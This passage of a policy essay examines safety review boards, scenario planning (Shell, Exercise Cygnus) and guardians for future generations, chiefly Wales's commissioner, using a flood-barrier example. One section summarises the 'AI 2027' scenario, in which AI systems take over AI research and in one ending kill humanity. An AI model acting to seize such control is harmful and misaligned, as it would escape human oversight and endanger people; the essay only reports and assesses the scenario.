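| UK Climate Change Committee | UK and devolved governments | Before each carbon budget, and every year | Ministers must publish reasons or a reply |
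| Authority proposed after Columbia | NASA headquarters | Before each launch, and whenever someone seeks a waiver | The standard stays in force |

Public advice works only if people have time to hear it and act on it. Campaigners could read the British plans and spend months preparing a court case, and the Artemis panel could repeat its advice in successive reports. Thiokol's engineers had only one evening before the launch, and the public learned of their objection after the crew had died. When a decision is quick and irreversible, a board needs the power to stop the work, because public advice will come too late.

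The case for a veto is weaker when the disagreement is about values. Engineers can judge whether a rubber seal works in freezing weather, but how quickly Britain should replace gas boilers also depends on who pays and what else the money could do, and voters expect a say in that. An unelected committee that could block a national budget would soon make enemies, and John and MacAskill's examples from Israel and Hungary suggest that it might not survive their opposition.

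The port city could use both kinds of power. The board could advise publicly on the barrier's height, and the council would have to reply. But if the steel in a gate failed a standard the council had set in advance, nobody could install the gate without the board's waiver. This is close to the Navy's method. Its advantage is that the project director has to show that the steel is safe enough, so the board does not have to show that it is unsafe, as Columbia's engineers had to do with the wing.

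### What a board costs

Project managers complain most about delay. Suppose the city's board can delay the sale of the strip of shore for a year while engineers work out whether the barrier needs the land. At 3% interest, waiting a year for the $20 million price costs $0.6 million, and the study costs perhaps $1 million. A mistaken sale would lose about $237 million, which is the $257 million in extra construction less the sale price. The delay is therefore worthwhile even if it prevents only one mistake in about 150 sales. But each year of delay to the mayor's embankment brings an expected $1 million of flood damage, so a board that can delay protective works should have a deadline for deciding.

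Boards and outside critics also raise false alarms. The heat shield on the uncrewed Artemis I capsule came back in 2022 with unexpected damage, and NASA decided to fly four astronauts around the Moon with a nearly identical shield and an altered re-entry path. Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, called the decision "crazy", and other former employees also opposed it (Wattles, 2026, *Artemis II’s return to Earth will test Orion’s biggest flaw*). The crew landed safely in April, and NASA (2026) announced in October that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected.

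Camarda may have been wrong, but the landing alone is poor evidence of it. Even if the flight had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, the crew would probably have come home safely. Foam struck shuttles for 22 years before it destroyed one. The engineers' examination of the heat shield is much better evidence, though NASA was assessing its own work. The safety panel had also looked at Artemis II and expressed confidence in how the agency was handling the known risks. That matters because a board that objected to every flight would not have helped anyone decide about this one.

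A more serious worry is capture, in which the board gradually adopts the outlook of the people it reviews. NASA's safety offices had a reason to go along with the programmes that funded them. The panel was formally independent, but the administrator appoints its members, and it too approved the 1996 contract. Long fixed terms, funding from outside the project and staff who can run their own tests all help, but they don't fully protect a board whose experts have spent their careers in the same small industry. If the board publishes the evidence behind its advice, others can at least check whether it has become too lenient.

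Managers may also stop looking for danger because they think the board will find it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cautioned that extra layers of protection add complexity and can themselves cause failures. To keep anyone from treating safety as another department's job, the Navy gives safety duties to the engineers who own the technical requirements and has a separate group check compliance. In the port city, the project director would have to approve the steel in writing before the board reviewed it. If the board then found a flaw she had missed, the council could ask her to explain it.

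## Does scenario planning change what organisations do?

The port city's review board can check the barrier's steel against a standard, but the standard depends on how high the engineers expect the sea to rise. If the engineers all assume the same rise, the board may approve a well-built barrier of the wrong height. Scenario planning is meant to expose such assumptions. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) explains the reasoning: the future is uncertain, so people should prepare for several plausible versions of it as well as the one they expect.

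### Four futures for one harbour

Planners start by choosing a decision, in this case which barrier to build, because a question as broad as "what will the city be like in 2056?" gives them nothing to test. They then list what could affect that choice and pick the uncertainties that matter most. The ageing of the city's population matters, but they can predict it fairly well. They know much less about how fast the sea will rise and whether the port will stay in business.

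Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures, such as a fast-rising sea with a busy port, or a slow-rising sea with a closed one. The planners write a short account of how each could come about, then test the possible barriers against them. In this example a slow rise calls for a low barrier and a fast rise for a high one. (The figures are invented and leave out discounting.)

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if the sea rises fast |
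|---|---|---|
| Low barrier | $100 million | $300 million, including a high barrier to replace it |
| High barrier | $200 million | $200 million |
| Low barrier that builders can extend later | $130 million | $220 million, including the extension |

The extendable barrier is never the cheapest plan, but it never costs more than $30 million above the cheapest, while either of the other plans could cost $100 million more than necessary. The extendable barrier has the lowest average cost if the chance of a fast rise is between about 27% and 78%. Below that range the simple low barrier costs less on average, and above it the high one does. The council therefore still needs to estimate the probability, but a rough estimate is enough.

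The port's future affects who pays for the barrier, because the barrier fund's income from port fees would stop if the port closed, however fast the sea was rising. An appraisal that assumed the port would stay busy would have left out this risk.

Finally, the planners name early signs that would show which future is happening. Suppose a city's sea wall is adequate only until the sea has risen by 30 centimetres, and a new barrier takes fifteen years to build. If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, work has to start when the sea has risen by 15 centimetres. At 5 millimetres a year, the city can wait until the rise reaches 22.5 centimetres. A fund that released its money at 20 centimetres would be five years late in the fast case, so the city has to track the speed of the rise as well as the height.

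### RAND, Shell and the oil shock

Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, Herman Kahn wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. According to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), Royal Dutch Shell was the first company known to have used the method, in the late 1960s.

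Shell's planners, led by Pierre Wack, warned its directors in 1972 and 1973 that cheap oil might soon end. They reasoned that some exporting countries were already earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to pump more. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Other companies took notice, and by 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenarios.

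Shell's planners had clearly described an oil price shock to its managers before one happened, but it is much less clear that the scenarios explain how well the company did afterwards. The best-known account is by Wack, one of the planners, who published it in 1985 after leaving Shell. The planners credited their work with persuading managers to cut back on new refineries sooner than competitors did, but nobody knows what those managers would have done without it. Expecting higher oil prices did not always lead to good decisions, since Shell also bought into an American nuclear reactor business and lost heavily on it. A company whose managers ignored a good scenario, or whose planners wrote a bad one, had little reason to publish the story.

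### Experiments on students and transport experts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring people's opinions before and after they use scenarios. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had business students forecast figures such as a company's market share and give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less overconfident. Schoemaker thought scenarios worked by using one mental error to counteract another. People often find a detailed story more believable than a bare statement, even though every added detail makes the story less likely. They may therefore believe a vivid account of a collapse in sales more than they should, which helps correct their overconfidence in their original forecast.

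Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. Psychology students who read scenarios became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of things like world population than students who had not. Only their study had a control group, but Schoemaker's students were also forecasting matters they knew more about, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

Phadnis and colleagues tested people who do this kind of work, in workshops for executives, shippers and public planners at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. In the first two workshops, the experts began by saying whether the agency should make each of about fifteen investments, such as a road or a rail line, over the next thirty years, and how sure they were. Each then spent the morning in a group working on a single scenario. They divided 100 points among the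 investments by how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed up to three as wasteful. They then answered the original questions again, heard from the groups that had studied other scenarios, and answered a third time.

At the port, 198 of 285 judgements had changed by the end of the day, but the experts' average confidence hardly moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. The scenarios did change their opinions of particular investments. When a group had rated an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of changed judgements became more favourable, and when it had rated one wasteful, 69% became less favourable. Experts who were certain at the start changed their judgement in only 19 of 52 cases, though they could not have become more certain.

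At the federal workshop, 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and investing in more flexible ways. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% to 50%. This shift is useful for a city considering an extendable barrier, but half the answers still favoured the least flexible option.

None of the workshops had a control group. People who answer the same question twice in a week often give different answers, and the researchers counted even a small change in confidence as a change of judgement. The direction of the changes is harder to explain by chance. However, the experts had just rated the same investments themselves, and may have wanted to be consistent. They also did not have to live with the consequences of their advice. The study did not check whether the agencies built anything different, or whether the experts still held their new opinions a month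 later.

### Do companies that look ahead earn more?

The most ambitious attempt to measure results followed companies for seven years. For *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) invited 467 companies to join a survey in 2008 and got usable answers from 83 European multinationals. They scored each company's need for foresight by how complex and changeable its environment was, and its practices by how well it spotted changes, interpreted them and tried out responses. They called the 36% whose practices matched their needs "vigilant" and the 16% that did more than they needed "neurotic". The other 48% did too little.

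By 2015 the vigilant companies had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 12% overall. Their stock-market value had grown by 75%, compared with 25%. These figures are the source of the claims, popular with consultants, that foresight raises profitability by 33% and growth in market value by 200%.

Well-run companies may have both good foresight departments and good profits without one causing the other. Rohrbeck and Kum checked the 2008 figures for this and found that the most profitable companies were then less well prepared than the least profitable. That makes it unlikely that successful companies simply had more money to spend on foresight. But a struggling company that sets up a foresight unit may also be replacing its managers and closing loss-making factories, which could also raise profits. Companies near the bottom also have more room to improve, so some would have improved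 anyway, though that alone wouldn't lift them above the average.

The study did not control for spending on research, earlier performance or who owned the company. It had profit figures for only 70 companies and market values for 42, and some of those missing may have failed or been taken over. The researchers treated any gap above 15% as significant, which doesn't rule out chance in so small a sample. None of the questions about a company's practices asked specifically whether it used scenarios. A reasonable reading is that companies that pay attention to change tend to do better. The port city can't use the study to estimate how much it would gain from a scenario workshop.

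### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, three years before COVID-19, Britain acted out a pandemic scenario in an emergency exercise called Exercise Cygnus. More than 950 people, including staff from government departments, the health service and six prisons, spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The pandemic was already in its seventh week and would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the organisers drew 22 detailed lessons from the exercise and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic.

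Ministers discussed pandemic flu the following February. They agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for several kinds of pandemic, and look at more radical ways to slow transmission. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but its work plan left out all three of the ministers' ideas, and the ministerial committee never met again.

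The board missed its early 2018 deadline and didn't meet at all between November 2018 and November 2019. Many of the officials who should have been preparing for a pandemic were working on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, when thousands had already died in the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons had still not been fully implemented across the UK.

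The exercise led officials to draft emergency legislation and do some of the planning for excess deaths. Ministers told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff and enlarged the stocks of critical medicines. The Inquiry found that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

Cygnus may also have done some harm by making people feel prepared. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the exercise and the board had reassured him, because there was a structure to deal with the problem. He would have had more reason to worry if he had heard only that work on 14 lessons was unfinished.

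Even if officials had completed all 22 lessons, Britain would have been poorly prepared for COVID-19. The scenario began seven weeks into an outbreak, so participants never practised stopping one. Eight months earlier, a smaller exercise called Alice had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that had recently spread in South Korea. Participants asked for a paper on the Korean response and a plan for quarantine, but the health department did not assign the work to anyone. No one combined the two exercises to ask what would happen if a disease like MERS spread as widely as flu.

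South Korea enlarged its network of testing laboratories after its MERS outbreak, and in January 2020 it quickly found and isolated people carrying the new coronavirus. So a health ministry can learn from living through a disaster, even if individual voters seem not to.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its design. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* call for governments to publish the findings within three months unless national security prevents it. Governments would also have to publish an action plan within six months and keep the documents in a shared archive, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Such a rule could have helped local councils in 2017. Their national association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another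 body had gone to court for it.

The government held a national exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. That November the Inquiry published its second report, which put planning for multiple scenarios first among its ten lessons, according to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). A deadline for an action plan improves on Cygnus, but officials can publish a plan on time and still not carry it out. The more useful evidence will be how many of Pegasus's lessons are complete three years later.

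### Offices that keep looking ahead

Some governments have set up permanent offices so that foresight doesn't depend on an occasional exercise. Three of the best known have very different relationships with decision-makers.

| Office | Main work | Who has to respond | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Scenarios and training for the civil service | Nobody outside government | Since 2009, under one ruling party |
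| Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | Government and parliament, once each term | Since 1993, through many coalitions |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Technical studies for Congress | Nobody | 1972 to 1995 |

Singapore's centre works inside the government, close to senior officials. John and MacAskill report that it has been influential in the civil service and has made the country more willing to consider unlikely but very damaging events, but they don't name a decision it changed. Its survival is weak evidence that the model is durable, because the same party has governed Singapore since before independence and the centre has never faced a hostile new government.

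Finland's committee is made up of MPs from different parties. The government submits a report on the future once each parliamentary term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It rarely handles bills, which makes its effect on laws hard to trace. This also means it threatens few people, which probably helps explain why it has lasted. When COVID-19 arrived, Finland was unusual in having large stocks of masks and other supplies, but these came from its National Emergency Supply Agency. That agency has a legal duty to keep reserves and a levy on energy to pay for them.

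The American office had a good reputation with the staff who read its work, but few people outside Congress depended on it. In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to show that Congress could cut its own spending, so it stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year, without having to repeal the law that created it. John and MacAskill suggest giving future research offices the power to require a response from the legislature. That would make their advice harder to ignore, but it wouldn't have saved the American office, because Congress controlled its whole budget.

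### *AI 2027*

Scenarios can also be written for the public. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how AI systems might take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. In one of its two endings, the leading American company keeps racing against China and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control. The authors presented the story as their best attempt at a forecast and invited others to write alternatives. They wanted people to argue about particular events instead of general hopes and fears.

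Unlike in the barrier exercise, no organisation was using the scenario to choose between plans. But the authors attached dates to events, which made their errors easy to find. In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. At that speed, a development they had expected after twelve months would take about eighteen. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. Authors grading their own work have some freedom to decide what counts as a hit, but few published scenarios get any such check. One year's results are also weak evidence about the scenario's most important claims, which concern later events, and researchers still disagree widely about when those might happen.

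Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. Two months later the administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*, which is close to what the scenario warned against. Vance may have taken the scenario seriously and drawn a different conclusion, or it may have had no effect on him. No law or budget is publicly known to have changed because of the scenario.

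### Attaching an obligation to a scenario

After its workshop, the port city has four written scenarios and a better idea for a barrier, but nobody is yet required to act on them. If the council files the report without acting on it, the city could be as unprepared for the next flood as Britain was for COVID-19. Chermack's *Scenario Planning in Organizations* treats implementation as a separate phase after the scenarios are written. An overworked council is most likely to skip that phase.

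To avoid this, the council could adopt a short rule on the day it accepts the scenarios. Each January the harbour master publishes the sea level and its average yearly rise over the past ten years. If the sea is 15 centimetres above today's level, or has been rising by more than 7 millimetres a year, the city engineer must propose a barrier within six months. The barrier fund pays for the design, and part of the fund's income comes from a source other than port fees, in case the port closes. The council may reject the proposal, but only by a recorded vote with published reasons, and the engineer must resubmit it the following year.

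Each part of the rule addresses something that went wrong after Cygnus or Alice. The rule names the engineer responsible, whereas nobody was responsible for the quarantine plan. The design money is already set aside, so another emergency is less likely to absorb it. The proposal also returns to the council every year, so the council can't mistake having a plan for making progress.

The rule requires the council to decide, but not to build. Ten years of fast rise might be a temporary fluctuation, and in the slow future the sea would pass 15 centimetres about fifteen years before construction had to begin. An early alarm would lead only to a study and a vote, whereas a rule that ordered construction automatically could cost the city $100 million for a barrier it didn't need.

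The rule doesn't cover a danger that none of the four futures includes, such as a flood from the river. Every few years, the council could ask people who had no part in the workshop to look for futures that it missed, much as the Inquiry wants outside experts to challenge pandemic exercises. If they find one, the council would have to choose another early sign and another official to watch for that sign.

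## What can an official guardian for future generations achieve?

The port city's new rule requires an engineer to propose a barrier when the sea reaches a certain level, but nobody has to object if the council sells the land the barrier would need. The council could give that job to a guardian for future generations, who would read its plans, work out how they would affect residents not yet born, and argue for those residents at council meetings. Her influence would depend on how the council has to respond to her, who pays her and who can remove her.

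Israel, Hungary and Wales have each set up an office of this kind, with very different powers.

### Two offices that did not last

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and put Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, in charge. He could comment on bills in most fields except defence and foreign affairs, and could demand information from ministries. His most useful power was that Knesset committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. When a government was rushing to pass a budget, a request for a few more weeks could work almost like a veto. Knesset members complained that the commission cost too much and interfered with their work. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor.

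Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as its commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints from the public, see official documents, take part in court cases and ask authorities to suspend decisions that threatened serious environmental damage. His office opposed, for example, a straw-burning power station planned near the Tokaj vineyards, a World Heritage site. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, which merged the separate ombudsmen into one office from January 2012. The advocate for future generations became a deputy in that office, who can investigate and advise but must persuade the chief ombudsman to go to court.

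The new constitution did mention future generations, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on that text to stop a law that would have let people drill certain wells without a permit.

| Office | Strongest power | Resources | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2001–2006 | Time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a bill | A small staff inside parliament | The Knesset appointed no successor |
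| Hungary, 2008–2012 | Going to court and seeking the suspension of harmful decisions | A few dozen staff | Parliament merged it into a general ombudsman's office |
| Wales, since 2016 | Reviewing public bodies, which must follow its recommendations or explain why not | £1.68 million in 2024–25 | Still operating |

### Do stronger powers shorten an office's life?

The table fits John and MacAskill's view that milder institutions are less likely to be repealed. The two offices that could obstruct a government lasted about five years and less than four, while the weaker Welsh office has lasted more than ten. But three cases are very few, and this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight if every such office had an even chance of lasting ten years, whatever its powers.

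Each case also has another explanation. Hungary's new constitution also ended the separate offices for data protection and minority rights, so Fülöp's powers may not have been the reason he lost his office. In Israel, Shinui, the party that had promoted the commission, lost all its seats in the 2006 election. In Wales, Labour led every government from 1999 until May 2026, so the commissioner's office spent its first ten years under the party that had created it.

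Bodies with little power can also be short-lived. The American Office of Technology Assessment and the UK's Sustainable Development Commission could only advise, and both closed, the latter in 2011 after ministers withdrew its money. But New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an office that can investigate but not give orders, has existed since 1987. The power to obstruct probably does make enemies among legislators, as Israeli members of parliament said. Giving up that power may not make an office safe, though, because few people would fight to keep an office that changes little.

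### What the Welsh law requires

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 works mostly by placing duties on public bodies, whose work the commissioner monitors. Minnis (2026) counts 55 bodies subject to it in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, including the Welsh ministers, every local authority and the health boards. Each must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven national goals, including a prosperous, a resilient and a healthier Wales. It must publish a statement explaining how it will pay for the steps it plans and when it expects to finish, and report on progress every year. When choosing those steps, it must balance short-term needs against long-term ones, try to prevent problems, and involve the people affected.

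If the port city were in Wales, the Act would therefore require its council to show that it had considered the flood of 2056. The council would still decide whether to build the barrier or repair the roads.

Two officials check the work. The Auditor General must examine every body at least once between elections to the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. The Future Generations Commissioner, whom ministers appoint for seven years, acts as a guardian of future people's interests. The Commissioner can give advice, carry out research and, under section 20 of the Act, formally review how far a body is protecting future generations' ability to meet their needs.

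The commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review, which can end in recommendations that the reviewed body must take all reasonable steps to follow. The Act lets the body decline if it is satisfied that it has a good reason, or if it prefers another course of action, as long as it publishes its reasons, so in effect the body is only obliged to respond. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, completed two reviews, of public purchasing in 2020 and of the Welsh Government itself in 2022. Her successor, Derek Walker, took office in March 2023 and did not start one until November 2026.

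Courts have added little to the Act's force. When campaigners relied on it to fight a school closure in Neath Port Talbot, a High Court judge called its main duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and would not let them use it to challenge the decision.

### The M4 relief road

Supporters of the Act most often point to a motorway that Wales did not build. The Welsh Government wanted a 14-mile, six-lane road south of Newport to relieve the country's busiest stretch of motorway. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. Howe opposed it at the public inquiry, while the government's lawyers argued that it was compatible with the Act. The inspector agreed with the government that the road was in the public interest, and thought objectors had overstated the environmental harm. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road anyway in June 2019. By then the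 government had spent more than £100 million on the plans, and the estimated cost had passed £1.6 billion.

The commissioner's office claims some of the credit. In October 2026 Walker said that the Act had helped to protect habitats and spare future generations the cost, as Emily Price reported in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. He may be right, but Drakeford gave two reasons for his decision and treated each as sufficient. His cabinet would not commit the money, and he gave more weight than the inspector had to the damage to the Levels. The lack of money could have led to the same decision without the Act. At the inquiry, the government and its own commissioner also applied the Act to the same road and came to opposite conclusions, which shows how much room it leaves for interpretation.

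The decision has at least held. Labour and Plaid Cymru voted down a Conservative attempt to revive the road in 2025, and the Plaid Cymru government that took office in 2026 prefers public transport and smaller changes to the roads.

### A clearer effect on words than on budgets

Outside the M4 case, the evidence of changed decisions is thin and mostly concerns small decisions. Stephen Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* reports that Câr-y-Môr, a seaweed farm in Pembrokeshire, used the Act to appeal successfully against a short-term licence. The length of a licence matters a good deal to a business that plans in decades, and this is the kind of specific, reversed decision that the first of the two tests requires.

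The office's own account of its year, *A year of impact, powering change*, makes larger claims. All of the local boards that bring public services together are now assessing climate risks, up from half before Walker recommended it in 2025. That is quick progress on a matter that does concern the future, though assessing a risk does not by itself reduce it. The number of public bodies accredited for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, has also risen by 38%. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* put that number at 13 in April 2025, so the rise probably means five more public bodies.

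Auditors looking across the whole public sector were less impressed. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning, but "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some organisations had given the Act little or no explicit thought. Of four new regional committees, only two published their objectives by the legal deadline, and some of the people auditors spoke to seemed unaware that they had any duties. The Act had made the least progress in the planning of finances, staff and buildings, where long-term aims would have to turn into spending. The Auditor General asked for a review of the Act in 2020, and asked again in 2025 because many of the same obstacles remained.

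The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) reached much the same view, describing mixed results and noting sceptics' complaint that the Act had no teeth. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned the committee about "future-generations washing", in which officials adopt the Act's vocabulary and carry on as before. The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a Labour member who had scrutinised the original bill, feared a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". Several witnesses, including Howe, said it is hard to prove that the Act caused any particular decision. Most witnesses thought the commissioner was good value for money. The Auditor General had not assessed whether the Act itself was good value, and said that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible.

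The Welsh Government's replies to Walker's 2025 recommendations help to explain how a duty to respond can produce many documents but little change. *Annex 1* (2026) responds to the 46 recommendations he addressed to ministers. He asked for responsibility for the Act to stay with the First Minister. Ministers accepted this "in principle" but said another cabinet member would remain in charge until the election. They accepted a recommendation on river restoration but would not promise long-term money for it because that would bind future governments. They marked his request for a commission on the effects of AI on public services and jobs "not applicable" because they already had an advisory group and ethical guidelines.

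The ministers were right to leave large commitments to the next government, because an election was weeks away. The Act requires the guardian to report in the last year before every election, so ministers will often give the same answer. The timing does give the parties material for their manifestos.

### Paying the person who criticises you

The Welsh Government funds the commissioner who reviews it. The office received £1.48 million in 2018–19, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2018-2019* (2019), and £1.68 million in 2024–25, a 13% rise while prices rose by much more. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2025) had asked for £1.89 million that year. Calvin Jones, an economist who gave evidence to the Senedd committee, compared the office's budget with that of the public sector it is supposed to guide, which spends almost £30 billion a year.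 The office receives about £1 for every £19,000 the public sector spends.

An accounting rule harms the office more than the size of its grant does. The office may no longer carry reserves over from one year to the next, so it cannot easily save up for a section 20 review, the only part of its work that public bodies must answer. The committee called this unacceptable. It wanted the Senedd to appoint and pay future commissioners, and asked the next government to consider letting them take public bodies to court.

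NASA's safety offices had a similar problem, because the programmes they judged also funded them. Walker's position is somewhat better, since the law fixes his term at seven years and he reports to the Senedd. He has also been willing to annoy ministers. But a government that wants to weaken his office can do so without repealing any law, by freezing his grant while inflation reduces its value.

### The call to pause AI data centres

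In November 2026 Walker asked the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance on them. Mansfield's *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?* lists planned projects in Cardiff, Newport, Bridgend and Anglesey that would together draw more than 1.4 gigawatts, almost ten times the capacity operating in Wales in 2024. Walker wanted public assessments of the data centres' combined demand for water, energy and land, and an explanation of how the Act applied to them.

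He supported the call with a poll by Beaufort Research, which Stephen Price reported in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. The poll found that 29% of people in Wales were very concerned about the effect of AI data centres on natural resources such as water and energy, and another 37% were fairly concerned. The published account gives no sample size or dates. The 66% who were concerned also had not said that they wanted a pause, since people can worry about natural resources and still want the jobs.

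The commissioner's call was a public request with no binding legal effect. His listed powers don't allow him to halt or suspend a planning application, and the duty to follow his recommendations or explain why not applies only to those he makes through a section 20 review. Councils and ministers can still approve data centres, though they must comply with the Act's general duties.

Ministers can stop an approval, and they had recently done so. In August, after almost 3,000 people had signed a petition, they barred Cardiff Council from granting permission for one data centre while they considered whether to decide the case themselves, as Molloy (2026) reported in *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*. On 11 November, the day before the council's planning committee was due to meet, they took over the decision under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, according to Shipton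 (2026) in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*. Both steps came before Walker's call, and local campaigners can more plausibly claim credit for them.

The government did not agree to a pause. It said that it already had robust checks in place, was developing a planning policy for data centres and would publish an update before the end of the year. On 2 December Adam Price, the minister for enterprise and energy, announced that he was suspending investment in a rail testing centre at Nant Helen, a former opencast mine north of Neath. He said that talks with a private investor about an energy park and data centre there were "progressing positively", and that the plans should address the usual concerns about data centres (quoted in Shipton, *Welsh Government suspends investment in rail testing centre*). CPRW, a countryside charity, had backed the commissioner's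 call days earlier.

The announcement shows that ministers felt free to carry on with a plan of exactly the kind he had asked them to pause, without first publishing an answer to his argument. It was not necessarily a snub, because the idea was not new and no one has yet approved a building. Mansfield reported in *Decision looms over rail testing centre as £330m investment remains unsecured* that the company that runs the site was already hoping in the autumn to sign a contract with a data centre partner by the end of 2026.

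In the same week as his call, Walker launched a review of the move to renewable energy, which his office lists as a *Section 20 Review* (2026). If the review leads to a recommendation about data centres' power use, ministers will have to follow it or publish their reasons for refusing, but some of the projects may have planning permission by then. Section 20 is better suited to questions that will still be open in two years, such as how Wales buys goods, than to a rush of planning applications.

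### The United Nations declaration

Welsh officials have promoted their model abroad, and in September 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a milder version of the idea in its Declaration on Future Generations. The declaration is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on reforming international cooperation. Governments promised to take more account of long-term effects, use foresight and review their progress at a high-level meeting in 2028. The declaration is not a treaty, no court can enforce it, and states do not have to report to a guardian.

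Supporters had also wanted the UN to appoint someone to represent future generations. Negotiators discussed a high commissioner before the Rio+20 conference in 2012, but dropped the idea. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, revived it in 2021 as a special envoy, and the 2024 declaration only took note of his proposal. The post still appears to be only a proposal, as Stephen Price's early 2026 account of the Welsh office's tenth anniversary described it as "proposed". Guterres leaves at the end of 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor, at a time when the UN is short of money. An envoy would have no power over governments, and could at most ask them in public why they had not kept their promise.

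### Who may speak for people not yet born?

Suppose the port city's guardian tells the council to build the $200 million barrier before it builds a new hospital. Voters who disagree can remove the councillors, but the residents of 2056, for whom the guardian claims to speak, cannot remove her. They also cannot tell her that they would rather have inherited the hospital, so she may never learn whether she was right about what they want.

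Jess Riedel, a physicist who has written on John and MacAskill's proposals, develops this into a criticism based on public choice theory, the branch of economics that explains officials' behavior by their incentives. Elected politicians serve voters, when they do, largely because voters can punish them, but unborn people cannot punish or reward a guardian. Her career depends on people alive now, who appoint her, pay her, lobby her and praise her in the newspapers. She can therefore be expected to pursue their aims, or her own, and to describe these as the interests of the future. Giving her more power would not help, because it would only give others more reason to seek control of her office.

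The Welsh record gives this criticism some support. Walker has recommended free school meals up to the age of 16, a cabinet post for culture, arts and sport, and two portions of local vegetables in each free school lunch. These may all be good policies, but people alive today want them for their own reasons, and it is hard to explain why future generations would make them a priority. His case on data centres also rested partly on a poll of living adults. One reader commenting on the M4 dispute objected that future generations want jobs as much as green space, and the office has no way to show that the reader is wrong. Transport for Wales and Natural Resources Wales, both of which the commissioner monitors, were among the sponsors of the office's leadership academy in 2024–25, although the fees only cover costs.

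Other facts fit the criticism less well. The office opposed the government's own motorway and asked for a pause that ministers plainly did not want, which it would not have done if it simply served the government that funds it. Its remit is broad because an elected parliament included culture, equality and the Welsh language among the Act's goals, so the legislators are responsible if the list is too long.

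The political theorist Dennis Thompson accepts that the living cannot know what future people will want. He therefore argues, in *Representing Future Generations* (2010), for "democratic trusteeship", under which present citizens protect the ability of later ones to govern themselves. A trustee would make sure that the residents of 2056 can still choose, without having to guess whether they would prefer a barrier or a hospital. She would oppose the sale of the shore, because the sale would permanently rule out the barrier, but she would leave this year's choice between the barrier and the hospital to the council.

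Thompson's test offers an answer to the problem of unknown wishes and narrows what a guardian can claim. She still has discretion, because almost every large decision closes some options and opens others. A city that keeps all its open land free for its descendants, for example, will leave them fewer houses. The test works best on losses that nobody can reverse, such as a drained wetland or an extinct species, and helps much less with reversible decisions, such as those about school lunches. It also does not answer Riedel's question about incentives, since future citizens cannot dismiss a negligent trustee any more than they can a negligent representative.

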